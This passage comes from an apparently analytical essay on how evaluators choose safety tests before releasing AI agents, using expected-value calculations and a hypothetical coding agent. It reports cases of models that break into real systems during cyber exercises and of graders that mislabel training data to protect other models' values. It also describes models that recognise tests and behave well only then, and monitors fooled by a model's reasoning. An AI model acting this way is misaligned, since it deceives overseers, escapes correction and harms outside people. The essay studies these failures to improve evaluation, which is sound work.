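Each of these steps has its own decision boundary, and the boundaries can be far apart. With the coding agent's payoffs, limited release is better than no release until the probability of the hidden aim reaches about 22%, while broad release is better than limited release only up to 1.5%. A finding that raised the probability from 0.5% to 5% should therefore stop a broad release but not a limited one. Because the same test can change the decision at one step but not at another, a company that runs the same tests at every step will waste some of them.

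### Searching in stages

Evaluators can also save effort by using early results to decide where to look next. Anthropic did this on a very large scale after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for other cases. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, in two stages:

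1. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which were about 2% of the total.

This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It resembles the plan of running a second alarm test only after the first raises an alarm. The saving depends on the first stage, because Claude never looked at the 98% of transcripts that the simple scan did not flag.

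The aim was to find and count serious failures, not to decide whether to release a particular model. The results still bear on Anthropic's ratings. In the August report, the company argues that a model would probably have to attempt harm many times to succeed, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic didn't notice the roughly 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until it went back to look, after similar trouble at OpenAI.

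Anthropic's alignment tests adapt as well. According to a passage that METR quotes, the company generates several new prompts for each run and can develop them further in response to surprising behaviour. This is a good way to discover things, but surprising behaviour may not affect the release decision. For example, a coding agent that rewrote everyone's code comments in verse would surprise its testers and prompt many follow-up questions, but the company would release it broadly anyway.

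A rule aimed at the decision would also determine when to stop testing. Suppose the evaluator has three independent tests for the hidden aim, each with the same error rates as the earlier pair of alarms. If the first test raises no alarm, she can stop, because even if the other two did, the probability of the hidden aim would be only about 0.6%, too low to change her recommendation. An evaluator who wanted an accurate failure rate would run all three.

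Evidence also goes out of date, and for Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent this happened within weeks. In February, Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its August report covers the situation only up to July 15. The company has also published assessments of new models between reports. A decision-focused schedule would depend less on the calendar and more on whether a change to the model or its use could move the model across a boundary.

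### Pathways and thresholds

Anthropic and METR still mostly treat individual threats as a checklist. Anthropic argues that each of its pathways contributes little risk, and METR then gives a verdict on each argument. For Opus 4.6, METR fully agreed about five of the eight pathways. It mostly agreed about the other three but found significant problems with the reasoning. Those three pathways were subtle underperformance on safety research, poisoning of the data used to train later models, and sabotage of decisions within governments.

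Outsiders can follow a checklist, it doesn't need probabilities that nobody knows, and it makes it harder for a company to skip the awkward questions on it. But an evaluator with one more week would want to know which pathway to spend it on. The obvious candidates are the three pathways with weaker arguments, and she would choose among them by how much harm each could do and whether a week's work could plausibly change its rating.

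Anthropic's rules on automated research come closer to a boundary because they include explicit thresholds, which the company reworded in the August report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

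These two judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low, but they need different evidence. Someone judging whether the risk is low can stop measuring once every plausible estimate is comfortably small. Deciding whether the warning has been triggered requires measurements precise enough to show which side of the threshold the true value is on.

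## What if the dangerous goal is not on the list?

Anthropic's pathways and the evaluator's table of goals share the weakness that someone has to think of an entry before anyone can test for it. A developer can argue that its list covers the main threats, as the risk reports do, but the evaluator can't check that argument with the value-of-information formula. The formula requires a probability for each goal, a payoff for each option and a prediction of what an agent with that goal would do in the test, and she has none of these for a goal that hasn't occurred to her.

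### A fifth goal

Suppose the coding agent might want to control as much computing power as possible, and nobody at the company has thought of this. After a broad release, it could take over thousands of customers' servers, and the payoff would be −5,000 points. In a limited release, the supervisors would notice early and the payoff would be −200. The table shows what the evaluator would calculate if she knew about this goal and reduced the probabilities of the other four goals in proportion.

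| Probability of the fifth goal | Broad release | Limited release | Better option | Value of a perfect test for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5 | 56.0 | Broad | 0 |
| 0.1% | 69.4 | 55.7 | Broad | 5.0 |
| 0.2% | 64.4 | 55.5 | Broad | 10.0 |
| 0.5% | 49.1 | 54.7 | Limited | 19.4 |
| 1% | 23.8 | 53.4 | Limited | 20.3 |

Broad release leads by 18.5 points under the four listed goals, and it is 4,800 points worse than limited release under the fifth. The recommendation therefore changes at:

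18.5 / (18.5 + 4,800) = 0.38%

Even a goal less likely than the hidden hostile aim could reverse her choice. If its probability were 0.2%, a perfect test for it would be worth as much as Test B, which detects the hidden aim. But her table has no row for this goal, so she has no reason to look for it and will spend her budget on Tests B and C.

Good results from those tests can make the problem worse. If both are negative, she calculates that broad release is worth 99 points. But suppose the fifth goal had a probability of 0.5% before the tests, and an agent with that goal would pass both. Ruling out two other goals raises that probability to 0.55%, and the correct value of broad release is 71 points. Broad release is still the better choice, but by 13 points rather than the 39 she believes.

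More data doesn't fix the omission, because updating only moves probability among the goals already on her list. The list is misspecified, like the straight line the planner fitted to curved travel times.

### How a learner becomes sure of the wrong rule

Active learning has a similar problem, even when the right answer is on the list. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, describes a learner that has to sort cases along a line. It looks for a cut-off, and labels everything to the right of it positive and everything to the left negative. The cases fall into four groups:

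| Group, from left to right | Share of cases | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative |
| Second | 5% | Positive |
| Third, near the middle of the line | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive |

The best cut-off is between the first and second groups. It gets only the left half of the third group wrong, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels. With ten, there is a 60% chance that none come from the second group. In that case, the labels are negative on the far left and positive on the far right, so the learner puts its first cut-off near the middle of the line, in the third group. From then on, it always requests the label of the case closest to its current cut-off. These cases are all in the third group, so the cut-off settles at the middle of that group and the learner gets the whole second group wrong, an error of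 5%. Even unlimited labels would not correct this, because the learner never requests one from the second group.

The margin-based method for customer surveys could fail this way too. If the retailer's first model is confidently wrong about a rare kind of customer, it will place those customers far from any border, and she won't survey them. She surveys everyone during the warm-up, which gives some protection, and Liu and colleagues assume the remaining cases don't occur.

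Dasgupta's remedy is to judge confidence by all the rules still plausible instead of the single best one. The learner asks for a label wherever any two of those rules disagree. After the first few labels, every cut-off between the two end groups is still plausible. These cut-offs disagree about the second group, so the learner will ask about it.

This remedy works because the learner's candidates already included the best cut-off, but the evaluator's list may not include the dangerous goal. If the agent would handle a request for more servers in the ordinary way under all four goals on her list, she would never test such a request, because she picks tests where the goals disagree.

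### Finding errors that nobody expected

Researchers call a classifier's confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost worked with classifiers that help advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Those 20,000 will also include about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

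Checking the pages that the classifier is least sure about finds more errors per page checked, but these are mostly near misses. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid members of the public to find pages that would fool it. In the first design, participants didn't learn whether they had succeeded until human judges had assessed their pages. The next version showed them the classifier's verdict immediately, but they submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. In the final version, each task was limited to one kind of mistake. The bonus, up to 50 cents, increased with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

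The comparison was a standard check, in which people inspected equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence.

| Type of content | Errors among pages in the standard check | Errors among pages that players submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors players found. The errors players found also had a pattern, since a model trained on some of them could classify others quite well, but it was little use on the errors from the standard check.

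The percentages exaggerate the players' efficiency, because players could see how the classifier labeled a page before deciding whether to submit it. The severity of the errors is stronger evidence. The standard check found mostly errors near the decision boundary, and an evaluator who tested only near that boundary would have missed the worst errors.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated part of this search. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black, and it confidently labeled white dogs as cats. Their method groups the cases the classifier is confident about by their features and confidence level. It then checks one case from each group and returns more often to groups where it has found errors, while still sampling the others.

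They tested the method on images and on three collections of text, with enough labels for 20% of the confident cases. It did better than choosing cases at random or choosing the least certain ones. On the images, it soon chose mostly white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few white cats.

The method works only if errors occur in clusters and the features can describe those clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, no method can do better than blind search. An evaluator could group an agent's transcripts by task, tools and length, but the fifth goal might depend on something she didn't record, such as how many machines the agent could reach.

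### Behaviour that turned up in tests of something else

One case shows how a new hypothesis can emerge. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked broadly for harmful behaviour by AI agents. They wrote simulated workplaces, ran models in them with an auditing tool called Petri, and read the transcripts. In some audits, a Claude model graded what other models had done. The researchers noticed that this grader sometimes gave the wrong label when a model had refused to run an experiment that would distress fictional AI systems.

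They then tested this by giving a grader 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction, usually for understandable ethical reasons. The grader had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no. When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said that developers would instead use "compliant" transcripts to train that behaviour out, the figure fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

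Some graders still gave wrong labels when they had an explicit option to decline, at rates ranging from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from other companies mostly gave far fewer wrong labels, but the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the rates are not a fair ranking.

A list of possible goals for a coding agent would probably not have included protecting other models' values by mislabelling training data, and tests of the agent's code would not have revealed that goal. But once the researchers had the idea, they could test it with a simple experiment that changed one sentence.

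The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also discovered behavior that it had not set out to test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of models' cyber abilities in July. This network traffic, rather than the test's results, was the first sign that some of the agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

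Anthropic (2026) similarly admits that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. It had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real and simulated and had no solution within the permitted scope. However, Anthropic does not consider this a new kind of misalignment, because it had already reported milder cases of recklessness and biased reasoning. It knew about this kind of failure but had not tested the situation that brought out the severe form. An evaluator can miss a danger she has already named if she never tests the conditions in which it appears.

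### Keeping some tests random

The simplest remedy is to run some of the tests on tasks drawn at random from those the agent will do after release. This would give Dasgupta's learner some labels from the second group, but it must also weight them properly. Suppose it gets 900 labels near its cut-off and 100 at random. About five of the random ones come from the second group, and the cut-off misclassifies all five. But moving the cut-off to the best position would misclassify about 450 of the 900 labels from the third group. If the learner counts every label equally, it will leave the cut-off where it is.

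Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford's *Importance Weighted Active Learning* corrects this bias by giving more weight to labels the learner was unlikely to ask for, much as Wan and colleagues' directional method does. The evaluator can get much of the same benefit by reporting her random tests separately. If she pools the results, five odd ones could easily be missed among hundreds of passes on tests for the hidden aim.

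Random tests work best for common behaviour. If the agent does something in one task in N, she needs about 3N tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 tests for a behaviour that occurs in one task in 100, but 60,000 for one that occurs in one task in 20,000. She also has to recognize the behaviour when she sees it.

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, make random sampling more efficient. Their method divides the cases into clusters, samples at random within each one and splits the mixed clusters further. It samples less from a cluster only after finding that nearly all of its cases have the same label. An evaluator could group tasks by kind in the same way and stop testing a kind only after a run of clean results. After 59 clean random tests in a row, for example, she could be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves in at most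 5% of such tasks. That is a very weak limit for the rare behaviour that worries her most.

Choosing a share of the tests at random may mean finding fewer serious failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compared ways to choose tests for an airline's customer-service agent, using 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios. It scored each scenario by how serious a failure would be, so that a failed payment counted for more than a failed lookup. With 50 trials, its adaptive method found 86% of the failures, weighted by seriousness, that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while spreading the trials evenly found 25%.

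A simpler rule picked a scenario at random for one trial in ten and otherwise picked the scenario with the highest product of seriousness and observed failure rate. It still found 82%. Picking a modest share at random therefore seems acceptable, at least when the scenarios already exist. But the random picks all came from the same 70 scenarios, so neither rule will find a danger that appears in none of them.

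### Giving "something else" a probability

The evaluator could also add a "something else" row to her table for all the goals she hasn't thought of. If she gives that row a probability of 0.2% and the same payoffs as the fifth goal, broad release's lead falls from 18.5 points to 8.9. The hidden aim would then change her recommendation at a probability of about 1% instead of 1.5%.

The choice then depends heavily on a number that she can hardly estimate:

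| Probability of "something else" | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.38% | Release broadly, even without further tests |
| 0.38% to 0.74% | Release broadly only after further tests, such as negative results from both B and C |
| Above 0.74% | Choose limited release, even if B and C are both negative |

She can roughly estimate the risk from past surprises. If one agent in ten turned out to have an unlisted goal, and one in 50 of those goals was catastrophic, the chance that an agent has a catastrophic unlisted goal would be 0.2%. But she would need many agents whose goals she eventually learned, and catastrophic surprises may be too rare for her to estimate how often they happen.

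The extra row also doesn't help her choose which test to run. To value a test, she needs to know how likely each result is under each goal, and "something else" is too vague to give those probabilities. The row can still help her notice that the list is incomplete. Suppose the agent asks for more computing power than it needs in 12 of 1,000 random tasks, when she would expect about two such requests under any of the four listed goals. Under those goals, 12 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 500,000 such sets of 1,000 tasks. If she updated over only the listed goals, she would favour whichever fitted least badly, but the row for "something else" gives her a reason to stop and look for a new explanation.

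Safeguards can help even when no one has named the dangerous goal. If monitoring reduced the loss from the fifth goal under broad release from 5,000 points to 500, the recommendation would change when that goal's probability reached 5.8% instead of 0.38%. But monitors can miss things too. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious of the break-ins because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

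### Using broad audits to extend the list

A broad audit can supply the missing hypotheses, and aimed tests can then check them, as Lynch and colleagues did with the grader. Varied prompts seem to help. In experiments with *AuditBench* (2026), the benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, the most effective tools used other AI models to generate diverse prompts. How easily the auditing agent found a behaviour also depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the model to have it, so success on one kind of model may not carry over to another.

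The objection to broad audits is that they are expensive and less open-ended than they look. Few other organizations could afford a search as large as Anthropic's for further break-ins. Someone also always decides what to look for. Lynch and colleagues devised their scenarios in advance, and they warn that they deliberately looked for interesting failures and often tailored the details to particular models. The players in *Beat the Machine* could search the whole web, but only for the kinds of content the company had named. Anthropic thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

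*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* removes one of these limits. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, adjusting only a small number of parameters. This can reveal whether the model already had the behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what situation triggers it. It worked on models with deliberately hidden behaviours and on some models that had acquired such behaviours naturally, but the researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor still has to think of the behaviour first, so the method would help more with Anthropic's missing situation than with the evaluator's missing goal.

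Evaluators can rely less on their own imagination by drawing situations from records of real use, security logs and outsiders with a financial reason to find failures. Someone still has to notice what is strange about those situations.

A broad audit can also be worth more over several releases, because the evaluator can run any new test that comes out of it on every later agent. Suppose an audit has a 10% chance of giving her the idea of the fifth goal, and that goal has a probability of 0.2%. A perfect test for it would be worth 10 points, so the audit is worth about 1 point for this release, much less than Test B or C. If ten agents carry the same risk, the audit is worth about 10 points in total, before subtracting the cost of the tests.

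Anthropic has reused its discovery in this way. Its pre-release tests now include a faulty cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

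## What if the model or its developer adapts to where the tests are aimed?

A delivery company can time the same junctions every week without making them look faster than they are. But an AI system's developer may know what the evaluator is going to test, and the system itself may recognize a test. For either reason, the cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic now repeats before each release could gradually become less informative, even if nobody intends it.

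### Passing without being safe

Suppose Test B checks the coding agent for a hidden aim by giving it an easy chance to plant a security hole. Of 1,000 agents, 5 have the hidden aim, and at first the test catches all 5.

The company could then train those five on similar exercises until they pass. Perhaps two of them lose the aim, while the other three learn only to behave well in such exercises. Now 3 agents in 1,000 have the aim instead of 5, but all 1,000 pass, so Test B can no longer distinguish those three from the rest. An evaluator who doesn't know about the training will take a pass as proof that an agent is safe.

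A company can get a similar result without training on the test by building many versions of its agent and keeping the ones that pass. Suppose Test B misses one in ten of the versions with the hidden aim. Discarding the versions that fail cuts the share with the aim from 0.5% to 0.05%, but the remaining versions with the aim are all of a kind the test misses. If the evaluator runs Test B again and treats the result as new evidence, she counts the same evidence twice.

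The agent may also behave well because it recognizes the test. Its goal hasn't changed, so it could still plant a security hole in a real customer's code. The agent can recognize even a new test that the evaluator has shown to nobody.

### When Test B stops being the best test

Let *m* be the probability that an agent with the hidden aim passes Test B. The test saves 2,000 points only when it catches the aim, so:

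value of Test B = 0.005 × (1 − m) × 2,000 = 10(1 − m)

Test C, which detects the goal of making work look successful, is worth 8.1 points. Test B is worth less than that once *m* is above 19%. An evaluator who has time for one test and assumes *m* is zero will still choose Test B. If *m* is really 60%, she gets 4 points instead of the 8.1 she would have gotten from Test C. She will also be too confident after a pass, because the hidden aim still has a probability of 0.3%.

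Agents can escape Test C as well, and one that tries to make its work look successful has an obvious reason to do well on tests. If 30% of such agents passed, Test C would be worth 5.7 points, and Test B would be the better choice until *m* reached 43%. The evaluator therefore needs a rough escape rate for every test she compares. If she ignores these rates, she will probably overrate the tests for the goals with the worst consequences, because a ranking by value puts those tests first and those goals may also give an agent the most reason to pass.

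### Doing just enough to pass

A published pass mark gives the developer a definite target. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies people who know the rule that will judge them and can pay to change how they appear under it. In the simplest case, they pay for just enough change to cross the threshold, or for none if crossing costs more than it is worth:

distance to the threshold × cost per unit ≤ gain from passing

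Suppose the evaluator approves a broad release if the coding agent fakes its results in at most 2% of test tasks. The company gains 40 points from approval and loses 10 for each percentage point it takes off the measured rate. If the agent starts at 1%, the company does nothing. If it starts at 5%, the company gives up 30 points to lower the rate to 2%. If it starts at 8%, the company would lose 60 points to pass, more than approval is worth, so it doesn't try. Every agent that started between 2% and 6% ends up at 2%.

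If the money made the agents more honest, the evaluator got what she wanted. If it changed only their behaviour in tests, an agent that scores 2% could have a true rate anywhere from 2% to 6%, and measuring the score more precisely won't narrow that range. She could set the pass mark four points stricter than the rate she is willing to accept. But then an agent with an acceptable rate of 4% fails unless its company games the test. She also has to know what gaming costs and what approval is worth.

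### Drawing the tests at random

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper from 2026, study a developer that improves its model on whatever tasks will determine the score. The evaluator cares about every task that matters to society, weighted by how much it matters, but she knows only some of them. The developer may know others. Their game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how she will pick tasks and how she will turn the results into a score.
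2. The developer sees these rules and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator picks the tasks, by chance if her rules say so, and publishes the score.

If an evaluator publishes a fixed list of test tasks, the developer gains nothing from working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no combination of a fixed list and a scoring formula can guarantee that the developer chooses the model that is best for society.

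Now suppose she announces only that she will draw one of her tasks at random. The developer doesn't know which tasks she has, so it chooses the model with the best average score over all the tasks it thinks she might draw, which can include tasks she has never thought of. A developer that overestimates the evaluator may therefore work on a danger missing from her list. No aimed test could make it do that.

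How well this works depends on what the developer believes. The paper proves that:

loss to society ≤ 4B × D

Here *B* is the most that the choice of model can change performance on any one task. *D* is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the true importance of the tasks, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. If the developer's beliefs are exactly right, the loss is zero. The loss can't exceed *B*, so the bound is informative only when *D* is below a quarter. If there are four equally important kinds of task, and the developer rules out one and thinks the other three equally likely, *D* is already a quarter.

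A score from a single task is also very noisy. Averaging *k* tasks divides the variance by about *k*, but every task the evaluator publishes shows the developer what she tends to ask. For a developer that knows all *N* tasks and starts with the right beliefs, Truong and colleagues bound the loss after *t* rounds:

loss to society ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

With 400 tasks, this guarantee becomes meaningless after about 133 are published. That takes 14 rounds at ten tasks a round, or 133 rounds at one task a round. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

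The evaluator can counter the leakage by changing what she tests as she discovers gaps, such as through users' reports of failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 exam questions that drew on eight skills, only four of which the evaluator knew about. When she never corrected her mix of questions, the loss kept growing. When she moved a tenth or a fifth of the mix towards a newly discovered gap each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. Even at its worst, the loss was only a few thousandths of a point, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for its importance. The worst policy was to publish every task and rarely update, which the researchers say is the default for many benchmarks.

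This game assumes that a good score always means the model is good at the task. That assumption fails if the model recognizes tests, and drawing tests at random won't help if every test in the pool looks like a test.

### How well models recognize tests

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did better than its older ones. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, and they didn't measure whether models act on what they notice.

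AISI's October report shows how models' ability to recognise a test can make their results hard to compare. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded whether they tried to attack people outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Claude models were much more aware that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, and identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

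In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra instead described its tools' results as fabricated in its reasoning, and it attempted an attack in 32%. A model that believes nothing is real may behave worse in a test than in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence, partly because some models also say during real use that they are in a simulation.

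AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the report also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

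For its Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it recognized tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The 43% that cheema reports for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that met both conditions, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator needs this information to estimate *m*.

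A small experiment gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models an exercise that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Telling the models in one added line that the exercise measured their behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If recognising the test hid the coding agent's aim in the same proportions, Test B would be worth 9.3 points for an agent like Fable 5.1 and 2.1 points for one like Fable 5.2. However, shortcuts are not hidden aims, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

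Other results suggest that models don't always behave well when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. In tests of models that control robots, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

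Hsu and Arnesen's result matters most for a decision-focused evaluator. If all her tests check for the same hidden aim, a model is more likely to infer their purpose, and inferring the purpose seems to affect its behaviour more than merely detecting that it is being tested.

### Secret and unpredictable tests

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train on them. Published tests also leak in ways their designers don't expect. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a public benchmark and obtained its answers.

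The evaluator can keep her questions secret and still aim them, but the aim itself is hard to hide. Anyone who knows her payoffs and probabilities can work out that Test B ranks highest. To be unpredictable, she must sometimes run a test that ranks lower. Suppose she can run one test, the company can prepare its agent for one, and preparation lets 60% of the relevant agents escape. The table shows what her test is worth.

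| Evaluator's policy | Company prepares for B | Company prepares for C |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Always C | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| B 45% of the time, C 55% | 6.3 | 6.3 |

A company that knows she always runs Test B will prepare for it, and she gets 4 points. If she mixes the two tests, she can expect 6.3 points whichever one the company prepares for. In exchange, she gives up the chance of 10 points and runs the lower-ranked test slightly more often. This is a worst case, since most companies are not trying to make her tests useless. If she has the resources to run both tests, she should.

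Randomization therefore conflicts with concentrating effort on a predictable set of tests. It also has a drawback for outsiders, who, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, can't easily audit a private benchmark.

Making tests more realistic addresses the risk that a model will recognize them, but not the risk that the model or its developer will prepare for them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured GPT-5.2's test awareness in three ways, and all three rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in real use. But a test that closely imitates ordinary work will rarely give an agent a good chance to act on a hidden goal. The evaluator can add such chances, but this may make the work look less ordinary.

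### Evidence from inside the model

An evaluator could also look for signs of a goal, or of test recognition, in a model's internal activity. She can focus an internal measurement on the hidden aim as narrowly as she can a behavioural test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers using this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, though not perfectly. She could use such a classifier to give less weight to a pass when the model seems to have recognized the test.

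The model's own words are a weaker guide. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. This comparison can expose contrived tests, but the report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely even when they never mention a test.

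Detecting a hidden aim is harder than detecting recognition. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough reliably labelled examples of strategic deception to validate a detector. A model that researchers train to misbehave after a trigger phrase might be deceiving them, or it might be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. The company could also train its agent until the detector stopped reacting, which would leave the evaluator with the same problem as in Test B.

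### Monitoring after release

Monitoring observes the agent in real use, so the evaluator doesn't have to make a test look real. It is compatible with aimed testing before release, and it can catch behaviour that she never thought to test. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

Monitoring is most useful while the company can still change its decision with little loss. Suppose the coding agent spends the first tenth of its working life in limited release, and payoffs build up evenly over time. The delay lowers the payoff by 1.85 points on average. Catching a hidden aim in that period prevents the remaining 1,800 points of harm, so if the monitors catch a share *d* of hidden aims, the gain is 0.005 × 1,800 × *d*, or 9*d*. The gain exceeds the loss from the delay if the monitors catch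 more than about one hidden aim in five. An agent that waits for the broad release before doing anything harmful would get through this period too, so the company would have to keep monitoring afterwards.

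## What if the boundary is misplaced or the decision changes?

The coding agent's evaluator assumes that a broad release would lose 2,000 points if the agent had a hidden hostile aim. That number is a guess, and her choice of tests depends on it. If the true loss is above 5,700 points and her other payoffs are right, broad release was never the best option. Even if she places the boundary correctly, the company may then ask her about a different decision.

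### Guessed stakes

Let *L* be the loss from broadly releasing an agent with the hidden aim. The expected payoffs are then:

broad release = 84.5 − 0.005 × L

limited release = 56

They are equal when *L* is 28.5/0.005, or 5,700. The table shows how *L* affects the boundary and the value of each of the three perfect tests. Test A detects the harmless quirk, Test B detects the hidden aim, and Test C detects the goal of making work look successful.

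| Loss *L* | Best option before testing | Hidden aim's probability at which limited release becomes best | Value of Test A | Value of Test B | Value of Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Broad release | 8.4% | 0 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 2,000 | Broad release | 1.5% | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 5,700 | Tie | 0.5% | 11.4 | 28.5 | 8.1 |
| 8,000 | Limited release | 0.35% | 11.4 | 28.5 | 0 |

Test A is worthless only if *L* is below 3,420. If *L* were 8,000, the evaluator would choose limited release by default. Finding the quirk would then be useful because it would rule out the hidden aim and let the company release the agent broadly.

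An evaluator who is sure of a wrong estimate of the stakes can stop testing too early. Suppose running Test B lowers the payoff by 12 points. At the assumed loss of 2,000, its results would raise the expected payoff by only 10, so she skips it and recommends broad release. If the true loss is 8,000, broad release has an expected payoff of 44.5, while running Test B first would have given her 84.5 − 12, or 72.5. More tests of the agent's goals won't reveal her mistake, because none of them measures how much harm a hostile agent would do.

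A small chance of a much larger loss can also change the decision. If she is 90% sure that the loss is 2,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance it is 50,000, the average loss is 6,800 and limited release is better. Finding out which figure is right would be worth almost 17 points, more than Test A or Test C at those stakes. She might learn more by asking what access customers will give the agent than by testing it again.

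*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that decision-makers identify their simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. If the loss is 4,000 rather than the guessed 2,000, the guess is still true enough for choosing broad over limited release, but not for dismissing Test A, which would then be worth 2.9 points.

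### Finding where a plan fails

Water and climate planners often have to choose a plan without reliable forecasts. A reservoir may last for a century, and experts may disagree about rainfall, demand and costs over that time. Two methods, robust decision making and decision scaling, therefore start with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan under many combinations of conditions and record where it fails. They study how likely those conditions are only afterward, for example by comparing them with climate projections. In robust decision making, they also look for patterns in the failures and use them to improve the plan.

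The evaluator could do the same with the coding agent. Let *q* be the probability of the hidden aim, with the other three probabilities in their original proportions. Broad release does worse than limited release when:

q × (L − 200) > 27.6 × (1 − q)

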